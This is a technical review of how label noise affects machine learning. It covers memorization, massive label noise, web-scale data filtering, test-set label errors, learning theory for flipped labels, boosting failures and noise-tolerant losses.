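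Gamba and colleagues suggest that large networks do better on average because they fit correctly labelled images smoothly too, which outweighs the damage around the wrong labels. To test this, they changed 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Test error still showed double descent for the other 80 classes, but not for these 20. The result fits their explanation, but when wrong labels outnumber correct ones by four to one, even a network that memorized nothing would learn the class badly. They note that a better test would check whether a network makes more mistakes on new images that lie close to mislabelled ones, but they did not run it.

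### Harm and removal

A network can fit a wrong label without damaging the rule it applies to new examples if it still computes the correct answer for the mislabelled one. The addition models do this, and their memorized answers are small exceptions. The modular addition networks with heavy noise also learn the rule, but the weights that fit the wrong answers distort their output on new sums. Finding the right rule inside a network therefore does not show that memorization was harmless. A better measure is how much accuracy improves when the memorized part is removed.

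Maini and colleagues came closest to measuring this in image networks, with a training method called example-tied dropout. Some neurons in each layer are always active. Each training example also has a few neurons assigned to it, which are active only when the network trains on that example. After training, the researchers switch off all the assigned neurons. The table gives the results for ResNet-9 with 10% label noise, including results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

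| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before and after switching off | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3%, 3.1% | 79.3%, 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100%, 0.1% | 99.0%, 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6%, 1.4% | 89.5%, 89.6% |

Almost all the memorized labels disappeared, while test accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the other two datasets. These figures compare two states of one specially trained network, so they are only a rough guide to how much wrong labels lower an ordinary network's test accuracy.

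Switching off the assigned neurons also lowered accuracy on the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images, from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the network then got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. A network has to memorize a strange but correctly labelled picture in much the same way as a wrong label, so switching off these neurons removes both.

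Removing wrong labels from a network after ordinary training is harder. Resetting or retraining one layer is unlikely to work, since the other layers can usually reproduce the labels. Searching for the responsible neurons requires knowing which examples to check, and those neurons also help with correct predictions. Du and colleagues warn that attempts to reduce memorization could therefore damage a model's reasoning. Their own repair avoided this problem by using activations from a copy of the model saved before it had memorized the wrong answers, but anyone who has such a copy could use it instead of repairing the model.

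## Digit classifiers with 100 random labels for each correct one, and web-scale data

In most of the experiments so far, each wrong label replaced a correct one, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept every correct example and added α randomly labelled ones for each. At α = 100, a four-layer CNN trained on MNIST digits still classified 91% of new images correctly.

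### How the right label keeps its lead

Rolnick and colleagues drew the random labels from all ten classes, so about ten in every 100 were right by chance. With the original correct label added, the right class has 11 of every 101 labels, or 10.9%, and each wrong class has 10, or 9.9%. The noise rate η is therefore 89.1%, just below the 90% at which the labels would contain no information about the digits.

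For a single image, this lead is too small to be useful. The right label appears on average one more time than any particular wrong one, but the standard deviation of that difference is about 4.5. Choosing the most frequent of an image's 101 labels would give the right answer only about 15% of the time. Across 1,000 similar images, the average lead grows to 1,000 while the standard deviation grows only to about 141, so the right label is almost certainly the most frequent. A network that gives similar images similar answers in effect pools their labels.

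The same averaging happens in the loss. Let p_k be the probability that the network gives to class k. Over very many labels, the cross-entropy loss for an image becomes proportional to

−log p_true − α × (average of log p_k over all classes).

The second term pulls the probabilities towards equality. At α = 100, the loss is lowest when the right class has a probability of 10.9% and the others have 9.9% each, so the best prediction has very low confidence but still favours the right class. Rolnick and colleagues trained a two-layer CNN with this averaged loss, and its accuracy did not fall as α grew. When they trained it on actual random labels, accuracy did fall, but it fell less with larger batches, where more of the random labels' effects cancel out.

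It would be hard to tell from noisy labels alone that such a network had learned anything. A network with 91% accuracy on correct labels would score about 10.8% on test labels as noisy as its training labels, while guessing would score 10%. Rolnick and colleagues measured accuracy on correct test labels and picked the best of four learning rates at each noise level. They say that expert-checked test sets are still necessary.

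### Harder datasets and other types of noise

The table shows the results at the highest noise level for each dataset, with label shares calculated from the number of classes. The ImageNet figure is top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

| Dataset and network | Random labels per correct one | Labels on the right class | Labels on each wrong class | Accuracy |
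|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer CNN | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 101-layer ResNet | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer ResNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% |

The noise rate is above 80% in every row, but the ratio of correct labels to labels for any one wrong class varies widely. With 1,000 classes, the random labels are spread so thinly that the right class has about 200 times as many labels as any wrong one. Accuracy also depended on the network. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only about 40%.

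Evenly spread random labels are a convenient case, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested class-conditional noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. They made some wrong labels increasingly common, until the most common one was as frequent as the correct label. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were almost equally common. It made little difference whether the more common wrong labels belonged to classes that were easy to confuse with the correct one.

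Mislabelled images that don't belong to any of the classes did less harm. When the mislabelled images added to CIFAR-10 came from CIFAR-100, accuracy fell about half as much as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. Adding images of white noise did not lower accuracy.

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a CNN needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 at α = 50. We would expect this increase from counting labels. With n correct examples, the right label's lead grows in proportion to n and its standard deviation in proportion to √(nα), so n has to grow in proportion to α to keep their ratio the same. Rolnick and colleagues found that n had to grow slightly faster than this. The whole training set grows much faster, from 22,000 examples to 510,000.

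### Adding wrong labels and replacing correct ones

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which 5% label noise was enough to produce an error peak. One difference is the number of correct labels. If we add ten random labels for each of 50,000 correct ones, the dataset has 550,000 labels, of which about 100,000 are right, including random labels that are correct by chance. If we instead replace labels in the original 50,000 until the noise rate is the same, only about 9,100 are right. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct examples damages learning more than gaining wrong ones.

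The other difference is that their networks had little opportunity to interpolate. In most runs, they reused the same images for the random labels, so a single digit could appear 101 times with conflicting labels. A network always gives the same answer for the same image, so no network could match them all. A very flexible network could still learn the accidental mix of labels on each image, but Rolnick and colleagues did not measure whether theirs did.

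Conflicting labels on the same image do not by themselves explain the robustness. In a control experiment with 2,500 correctly labelled digits, Rolnick and colleagues put the random labels on other MNIST images instead, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. The network could in principle have fit all these labels exactly, but this would have required a larger network or longer training than fitting the 2,500 correct labels alone. Adding thousands of random labels therefore moves a network of fixed size further below the interpolation threshold, where it has to average over many examples.

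Looking for an error peak in this setting would require training networks of many sizes until they exactly fit the labels of unrepeated images, but Rolnick and colleagues compared only a few networks on each dataset. They showed that networks can learn from very noisy labels, but not what happens when a network fits those labels exactly.

### Images labelled by the web

Large web datasets and the diluted ones both contain very many examples, and networks rarely fit either exactly. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images, with almost no cleaning. After further training on ImageNet, their best network reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for the same type of network trained on ImageNet alone.

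The network they trained on all 3.5 billion images had 193 million parameters and saw each image about twice. With 17,000 possible hashtags, the interpolation threshold would be around 60 trillion parameters by Belkin and colleagues' rule of examples times classes. Mahajan and colleagues describe networks at this scale as prone to underfitting.

Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) say in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* that nobody knows how many of the hashtags were wrong. They say that about 20% of the labels are wrong in JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images. Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of noise by replacing hashtags at random. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy on the later task by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. According to Emam and colleagues, replacing 50% lowered it by 7 to 14 points, depending on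 the number of classes in the later task.

Testing on only one later task can also miss some of the damage from wrong labels. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), making 5% or 10% of the pretraining labels wrong slightly improved accuracy on new tasks with familiar types of images, but any amount of noise reduced accuracy on images that differed from the training data.

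Real labelling mistakes can be much more harmful than random ones. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) tested a language model trained to sort texts into categories. Its accuracy fell by only about 10% when 70% of the labels were wrong at random, but by up to 35% when automatic rules assigned the labels (weak supervision) and 50% were wrong. This is probably because a rule makes the same mistake on similar texts. If every text containing a certain word gets the same wrong label, that label is the most common one among those texts, so adding more of them does not help.

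### Captions that do not match their images

Many current image models learn from captions instead of class labels. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one network for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption produce similar outputs. The captions usually come from alt-text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing such data, gives the example of an image of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". Such a caption is useless, but it doesn't teach the model that a bicycle is something else.

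Models can learn well from these captions if there are enough of them. The ALIGN model in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) learned from over a billion noisy image-text pairs and performed strongly on many other tasks. Turning captions into class labels can discard most of their useful information. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reports that matching caption words to class names gave the correct label for less than 10% of one set of photographs. An ordinary classifier learned nothing from those labels, while a model trained on the captions reached 20% accuracy.

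### Filtering or more data

A trained CLIP model can also score how well a caption fits an image, and dataset makers use these scores to remove bad pairs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes one such dataset, LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pairs selected this way.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, tested whether such filtering helps. They started with 128 million web pairs and applied a filter like LAION's, which kept about 10% of them. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model with filtered data was ahead by 7.5 percentage points on average over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the model with unfiltered data was better. By then, the model with filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times. New noisy pairs had become more useful than further repeats of good ones, but this doesn't mean that the noisy pairs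 were harmless.

The choice of test also affects the result. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared one pass through 100 billion pairs, unfiltered for quality or language, with ten passes through a tenth of them. Using all the pairs hardly changed their largest model's error on ImageNet, which went from 25.6% to 24.9%, but reduced its error at identifying where household photographs came from, from 59.1% to 53.7%. In datasets of 5 billion English pairs, filtering with CLIP improved results on standard Western-centred tests but made them worse on tests of cultural diversity. A filter can remove unusual but correct examples along with the wrong ones.

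Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the strongest recent case against filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained language models on samples of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They compared their smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens (words or parts of words), with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than with none. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss.

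Mohri and colleagues added documents made of random letter strings and real web text with the words shuffled to the training data. In large models, the random strings did little harm, and the shuffled text often lowered the loss after enough training. Their explanation is that a large model can distinguish junk from other types of text and process it separately. This would also fit the white-noise images of Rolnick and colleagues, which looked nothing like the test images.

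Wrong statements in otherwise normal text are a closer match to label noise. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. In a small check of web pages related to exam questions in four subjects, they found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. They also analyse a simple model that predicts by a weighted vote of similar training examples. Let P be the right answer's share of the vote. Let ρ be the share of wrong examples that a filter keeps, divided by the share of right examples that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss by

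−log(P + (1 − P)ρ).

A filter that keeps every right example and half of the wrong ones has ρ = 0.5. It lowers the loss by about 0.29 if P is 0.5, but by only 0.025 if P is 0.95. If the filter removes a larger share of the right examples than of the wrong ones, ρ is above 1 and the loss rises. So filtering is most useful where wrong answers are common and the filter can recognize them. A filter that tests spelling or image quality may not recognize them.

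Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would work better without filtering at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and they expect filtering to remain important while computing power is limited.

Developers of image models still clean their data, though they don't always choose stricter filtering. *TuringViT* (2026) describes removing low-quality images from two web datasets, writing new captions for the rest and then filtering the captions. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes trying an additional filter on an image generator's training data, which already had new captions. The generated images got worse, and the score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, so the developers dropped the filter. A new caption can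 correct a bad label without discarding the image. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) cites evidence that long, carefully made captions allow training on far less data than ordinary web captions require.

### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Test sets contain wrong labels too, which affects how researchers judge all of these models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked ten widely used datasets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. It flagged suspicious examples using confident learning, which compares labels with a model's predicted probabilities. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged image, and the original label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. The last column counts the errors for which most workers agreed on a different label.

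| Test set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Clear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 (0.54%) | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 (5.85%) | 318 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 (5.83%) | 1,428 |

The method misses some errors. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they judged 16% to be wrongly labelled, which brings the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. But more than half of those errors were pictures that fitted two labels equally well, and only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly belonged to a different class.

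Existing label errors might explain the CIFAR-100 peak that appeared without added noise. If the training labels are wrong about as often as the test labels, roughly 2,900 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training labels are wrong, compared with 270 in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 estimate is higher than the 2,500 randomly added wrong labels (5%) that were enough to create a peak on CIFAR-10, though the comparison is rough because human mistakes follow patterns.

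Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test set. But on only the images with a clear correction, it nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first on the original wrong labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet18 rose from last to first. The team then removed correctly labelled images to imitate a noisier test set. ResNet18 overtook the larger ResNet50 on corrected labels once the originally mislabelled images made up 9% of the set, up from 2.9%.

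These were new images, so the large models had not memorized their labels. They must have learned which mistakes the people labelling ImageNet tended to make. Averaging over many examples removes random errors, but a model still learns any error that is common enough among similar images. Choosing a model by its score on noisy test labels can favour the one that copies these errors best.

The size of the reversal is less certain. Confident learning flagged images for which a ResNet50 predicted a different label from the recorded one, and the workers could correct a label only to the one the model predicted. This probably helped ResNet50 and similar models on the corrected labels. A parallel result for CIFAR-10 rests on only 18 images. Northcutt and colleagues tested models that others had already trained, so they could not vary the training noise. They leave open whether the large models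 learned the mistakes from wrong training labels, or whether developers favoured designs that happened to score well on wrong test labels.

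## Learning theory for randomly flipped labels

Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifiers could learn from labels that were 89% wrong because, over many examples, the correct label was still slightly more common than any single wrong one. Decades earlier, learning theorists had calculated how many examples this takes in the simpler case of two classes. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, assumed that each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. At one half, the labels would be random and contain no information.

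Their running example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by searching travellers. The official sometimes misses hidden contraband, or finds contraband that someone else planted in an innocent traveller's bag. The official's goal is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard that Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule whose clean test error is below ε.

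### How many noisy examples are enough

Suppose the official has N candidate rules, one of which is correct. If the labels are reliable, the official can discard every rule that disagrees with any example, and (1/ε) × ln(N/δ) examples are enough. With noisy labels, this method would soon discard the correct rule too. Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

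A rule with clean error R disagrees with the noisy labels at an expected rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R,

which is the two-class version of the earlier formula connecting noisy and clean error. The correct rule has the lowest expected rate, η. A rule with clean error ε has a rate that is higher by ε(1 − 2η), and the sample must be large enough to reveal this gap. In a survey, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sufficient number of examples as

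m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

The table uses Angluin and Laird's values for the customs official, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, with 1,000 candidate rules.

| Noise rate | (1 − 2η)² | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 900 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 14,400 |
| 49% | 0.0004 | 1,440,000 |

When label noise rises from 10% to 40%, the gap in error rate between the correct rule and one with 20% true error, measured against the noisy labels, shrinks from 16 percentage points to 4. Random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gap a quarter as large takes 16 times as many examples.

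Laird later showed that the number of examples needs to grow only with 1/ε, not with 1/ε² as in this formula. Two rules that rarely differ from each other have similar numbers of disagreements with the labels in any one sample, so chance is less likely to rank them wrongly.

The official does not need to know the noise rate η in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules estimates it. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guessed upper bound of 1/4 on η and raises it to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, drawing a larger sample each time, until the lowest disagreement rate is safely below the bound.

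### Information and computing time

The bound gives a number of examples that is enough to identify a good rule, but not a fast way to find that rule. Suppose each traveller has 100 yes-or-no attributes, and the correct rule is that a smuggler has every attribute on some unknown list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 10³⁰. The bound grows only with the logarithm of this number, so at 10% noise about 5,800 examples are enough. Checking every list against those examples would take far too long.

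Angluin and Laird proved that no fast method can always find the list that disagrees with the fewest labelled examples, unless all NP-complete problems also have fast solutions. They translated a network of points and lines into a set of labelled examples, with a positive example for each point and many copies of a negative example for each line. The list with the fewest disagreements then gives the smallest set of points that touches every line, and finding that set is NP-hard.

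This result applies to searching for the rule with the fewest disagreements, but a learner can find a good rule in other ways. Angluin and Laird's own fast method runs one hundred tests, one for each attribute, instead of searching through 10³⁰ lists. If having a large suitcase is on the list, travellers without one are never smugglers, so the official labels them as smugglers only by mistake, at a rate of η. If an attribute is not on the list, the rate among travellers without it is usually higher.

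### Undoing the noise in averages

Kearns generalized this idea in the statistical query model, which the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes. The learner uses only averages, never individual examples. A separate procedure calculates each average from the noisy data to within a chosen accuracy. One such average could be the share of all travellers who are smugglers without a large suitcase.

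1. Divide the examples by whether their label affects the answer. A traveller with a large suitcase does not count, whatever the label, so the noise matters only for travellers without one. Let p be the share of examples in this group.
2. Within the group, measure the share q that has the property according to the noisy labels. If t is the share according to correct labels, then q = η + (1 − 2η)t.
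3. Solve for t, which gives t = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).
4. Add r, the share of all examples that have the property whatever their label. The corrected average is

p × (q − η)/(1 − 2η) + r.

Suppose 30% of travellers have no large suitcase, the noise rate is 20%, and the official labels 35% of these travellers as smugglers. Then t is 0.15/0.6, or 25%. Since r is zero here, 7.5% of all travellers are smugglers without a large suitcase, so a large suitcase cannot be on the list. If the official had labelled only 20% of the travellers without a large suitcase as smugglers, t would be zero and a large suitcase could stay on the list.

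Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies any sampling error in q, so the required number of examples again grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². If η is unknown, the learner can try many closely spaced guesses and keep the rule that disagrees least with fresh noisy labels. Kearns proved that if a learner can efficiently learn a class of rules from such averages, the class can also be learned efficiently from randomly flipped labels, at any flip rate below one half. Methods that correct a neural network's loss for known noise rates use the same inversion.

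### Parity functions

A parity function is defined by a secret subset of the input bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. With correct labels, the subset is easy to learn, because each example gives a linear equation about which bits are in it. Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly by adding them together to remove unknowns.

Averages do not help, however. If the inputs are random bits, changing any one secret bit flips the label, so the labels are half 0 and half 1 for any query that ignores even one of those bits. A guess that gets all but one of the secret bits right is wrong half the time, the same as a guess that gets none right, so the learner cannot tell when it is close. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem* notes that statistical queries provably cannot learn parity functions efficiently on such inputs.

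Noise also defeats Gaussian elimination. The sum of k equations is correct only if an even number of them are wrong, which has probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)ᵏ/2.

At 10% noise, the sum of 20 equations is correct 50.6% of the time, so it contains almost no information. The sample bound still applies because there are as many parity functions of 100 bits as lists of 100 attributes. The same 5,800 examples are enough to identify the secret with unlimited computing time.

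Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives a faster method than trying every subset. For n bits and a constant noise rate, it takes time of about 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n, which is still far too slow for large n. The method runs in polynomial time if the secret bits all lie within a short stretch at the start of the input. Algorithms limited to statistical queries cannot learn even this restricted class efficiently, so some noisy problems can be learned efficiently only by other methods.

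In November 2026, Diochnos still listed efficient learning of noisy parity as a central open problem. Researchers widely believe it is hard, and several cryptographic schemes depend on that hardness. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) bases a hardness proof on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) still cites the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman for a closely related problem. Researchers have made progress on easier cases. For example, *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-Noise* covers low-noise problems with either few secret bits or few bits in each equation.

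*Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) points out that noisy parity is similar to learning with errors, which uses the same kind of equations with larger numbers and small numerical errors. Learning with errors is a basis of lattice cryptography, and Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* describes a new method from Anthropic for solving a problem in that field. The method does not by itself solve noisy parity, because attacks on lattices typically exploit the small size of the errors, and a flipped bit has no meaningful size.

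### A small dataset that defeats boosting

Most practical learners minimize a smooth loss instead of the number of disagreements with the recorded labels, and this can fail on very easy data. Boosting, for example, builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple rules. The best-known version, AdaBoost, adjusts the weight of one rule at a time to reduce an exponential loss, e^(−z), where z is the classifier's score for an example, multiplied by −1 if the recorded label is negative. Because the loss is convex, the penalty for a wrong answer grows at least in proportion to the classifier's confidence.

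Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their 2010 theorem on a class of smooth convex losses. These losses never rise as the margin (the label times the classifier's score) grows, and they approach zero for confident correct answers. For any such loss and any noise rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset of three distinct points that a straight line separates perfectly, yet the linear classifier with the lowest loss on the noisy labels has 50% error on the clean labels.

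We can build such a dataset for the exponential loss and 10% noise. Each example has two features, x₁ and x₂, and its correct label is always positive. The classifier computes the score ax₁ + bx₂ and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. With a = 1 and b = 0, it classifies every example correctly. But when 10% of the labels are flipped, the loss is lowest at about a = 1.27 and b = 2.01.

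| Features (x₁, x₂) | Share of examples | Score with a = 1, b = 0 | Score with the lowest noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 1 | 1.27 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 25% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 50% | 0.05 | −0.04 |

The classifier now misclassifies the third point, which makes up half of the data. One in ten copies of the first point has a negative label, and the loss on those copies rises steeply with a, which keeps a small. The first feature therefore adds only about 0.06 to the other two points' scores. Increasing b raises the second point's score five times as fast as it lowers the third's. Even though the third point has twice as many copies, increasing b therefore reduces the total loss until the third point is misclassified. With correct labels, a could keep growing and all three scores would become positive.

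The dataset in the theorem depends on the loss and the noise rate, so the theorem does not mean that a tiny amount of noise ruins boosting on any given dataset. For example, with 0.1% noise, the same loss classifies these three points correctly, and it fails only if the values are smaller than 0.05.

Researchers often test boosting on a larger version with 21 features, each +1 or −1, where a majority vote of the features always gives the right label. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) reports clean errors from 9.8% to 28.2%, depending on the method, after training on 800 examples with 10% of the labels flipped. These errors are well below 50%, but poor given that a majority vote makes none.

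### Richer models and other losses

The failure depends on the linear model as well as the loss. If the classifier could give each of the three points its own score, every score would settle at about 1.10, and every prediction would be right. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects later descriptions of the theorem, many of which omit the linear model and attribute the failure to convex losses in general. One of the more careful ones specifies that the learner minimizes the loss over linear functions.

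A richer model succeeds here because each point appears many times, mostly with the right label. But a photograph usually appears only once in a training set. A model that can give every photograph its own score can therefore fit each wrong label, so flexibility alone does not remove the problem.

Another response is to use boosting methods with a non-convex loss, which can largely ignore examples that they get very wrong. These examples are often mislabelled. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains that, under an ordinary convex loss, mislabelled copies of easy examples get large weights, while each hard but correctly labelled example gets a small one. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, a non-convex method, coped with flipped labels. However, a non-convex loss can have several local minima, and training may stop at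 a poor one.

Van Rooyen and others proposed a convex alternative in 2015, the "unhinged" loss 1 − z. The theorem doesn't cover this loss because it can be negative. Random flips multiply the part of the loss that depends on the classifier by 1 − 2η, so the best classifier of a given size stays the same. That classifier labels all three points above correctly. The unhinged loss belongs to a family of symmetric losses, some of which researchers have since used to train neural networks.

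Long and Servedio's reply was a second dataset:

- 25% of the examples are at (1, 0).
- 25% are at about (0.05, 0.999).
- 50% are at (0.05, −0.1).

All the correct labels are again positive, and a straight line can separate the data, but the classifier that minimizes the unhinged loss misclassifies the third point even without noise. The unhinged loss guarantees only that random flips do not make the classifier worse. Long and Servedio acknowledge that this loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

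### Noise that varies between examples

Under instance-dependent noise, the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be wrong even if the average noise rate is below one half. Angluin and Laird describe a population in which every correct label is positive. One type of example, 10% of the population, has a noise rate of 60%, and the other 90% has a rate of 48%. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that gets the first type wrong disagrees with only 47.2%, so minimizing disagreements would favor it over the correct rule.

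Massart noise, also called bounded noise, excludes such cases by keeping every example's noise rate at or below a limit η_max, which is less than one half. Each example that a rule gets wrong adds at least 1 − 2η_max to the rule's expected number of disagreements, so the correct rule again has the fewest expected disagreements. The earlier sample bound still holds with η_max in place of η. *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives a better bound, where the number of examples grows with 1/ε.

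Computing a good rule is harder than with a uniform noise rate. The correction for statistical queries subtracts a single known rate, but here the rate differs between examples, and the learner does not know where it is high. Even for linear classifiers, no efficient algorithm was known to work for every distribution of inputs until Diakonikolas and colleagues found one in 2019, which Diochnos calls a major breakthrough. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error against the noisy labels is at most slightly above η_max.

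This guarantee is strong when the noise is nearly uniform. If every example has a noise rate of 40%, an error just above 40% against the noisy labels means the classifier is almost always right. But if only 5% of the examples have that rate and the rest have correct labels, the correct rule has a noisy error of 2%. The guarantee still allows an error of about 40%, most of which could be mistakes on the noise-free examples.

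Deliberate corruption can be much harder to tolerate than either type of random noise. Diochnos presents a result by Kearns and Li for an adversary who can replace both the example and its label with probability η. No learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target error of 10%, that limit on η is about 9.1%. At that rate, if one type of example makes up 10% of the data, the adversary can show it with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one, so more data would never reveal which label is correct.

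### When the model can fit every label

These methods choose from a limited class of rules and assume that the best rule will disagree with some of the labels. A neural network that interpolates matches every label, so choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements would select the network over the correct rule. Angluin and Laird's estimate of the noise rate would also fail, because the lowest disagreement rate would be zero.

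The sample bound gives no guarantee for such a network either. To fit every possible labelling of m examples in two classes, a model has to include at least 2ᵐ different rules. The bound would then require m to be larger than

1.39m / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

which is impossible, since ε and 1 − 2η are at most 1. More data does not help as long as the model grows enough to fit it all.

The bound is a sufficient condition, so a network that does not meet it may still predict well. In linear regression, the minimum-norm solution can predict well when other exact fits do not. A guarantee for an interpolating network therefore has to depend on which exact fit training finds, and Angluin and Laird's count of possible rules is the same whichever one it finds.

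## Replacing cross-entropy with a noise-tolerant loss

The guarantees of learning theory don't cover a network that can fit every label, but its training loss still affects how readily it fits the wrong ones. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to examples whose recorded labels have a low predicted probability, and in a noisy dataset many of those labels are wrong. Replacing the loss is one of the simplest responses to label noise because the network, the data and the rest of the training procedure can stay the same.

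### Losses that add up to a constant

Ghosh and colleagues found a condition under which wrong labels do not change the best classifier. Take any prediction for an image and calculate its loss for each of the K possible labels. The loss is symmetric if these K values add up to the same constant, C, whatever the prediction is. (Symmetric noise is a separate idea, although the theorem needs both.)

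The clean risk is a classifier's average loss on new examples with correct labels, and the noisy risk is its average loss when those labels have symmetric noise.

The calculation follows the one for noisy test error. Correct labels contribute (1 − η) × clean risk. The losses for the K − 1 wrong labels add up to C minus the loss for the correct one, so wrong labels contribute η × (C − clean risk)/(K − 1). Adding the two gives

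noisy risk = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean risk.

The first term is the same for every classifier. If η is below (K − 1)/K, the clean risk has a positive multiplier, so the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. The formula for test error is the special case where the loss counts mistakes. C is then K − 1, because any predicted class disagrees with K − 1 of the K labels.

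Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target of 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class. If the recorded label has probability p, the loss is 2 − 2p, and the sum over all K labels is always 2K − 2. Cross-entropy, −log p, does not meet the condition because its sum depends on the prediction. With ten classes, the sum is about 23.0 when all probabilities are equal and about 41.5 when one class has probability 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each. Symmetric noise therefore adds a penalty for confident predictions to cross-entropy, but only a constant to MAE.

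Despite this penalty, the best prediction under cross-entropy still gives the right class the highest probability, though with less confidence, as with Rolnick and colleagues' digits. At 40% symmetric noise, that probability is 0.6, compared with 1 under MAE. With unlimited data, cross-entropy leads to mistakes only if the model cannot make the best prediction for each input, as with the linear classifiers on which convex losses fail.

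For class-conditional noise, Ghosh and colleagues need stronger assumptions. In each class, the correct label has to be more common than any particular wrong one, and some classifier has to reach a clean risk of zero. They also cover noise rates that vary between examples, provided that all the wrong labels for an example are equally likely. If the lowest possible clean risk is ρ and the highest noise rate is η_max, minimizing the noisy risk gives a clean risk of at most

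ρ / (1 − η_max K/(K − 1)).

With ten classes and a highest noise rate of 60%, this is three times ρ.

### Why absolute error learns slowly

On MNIST digits with 60% symmetric noise, Ghosh and colleagues' networks reached 98.0% accuracy with MAE and 58.9% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, they reached 53.3% with MAE and 30.8% with cross-entropy. Without noise, both losses gave about 78% on CIFAR-10.

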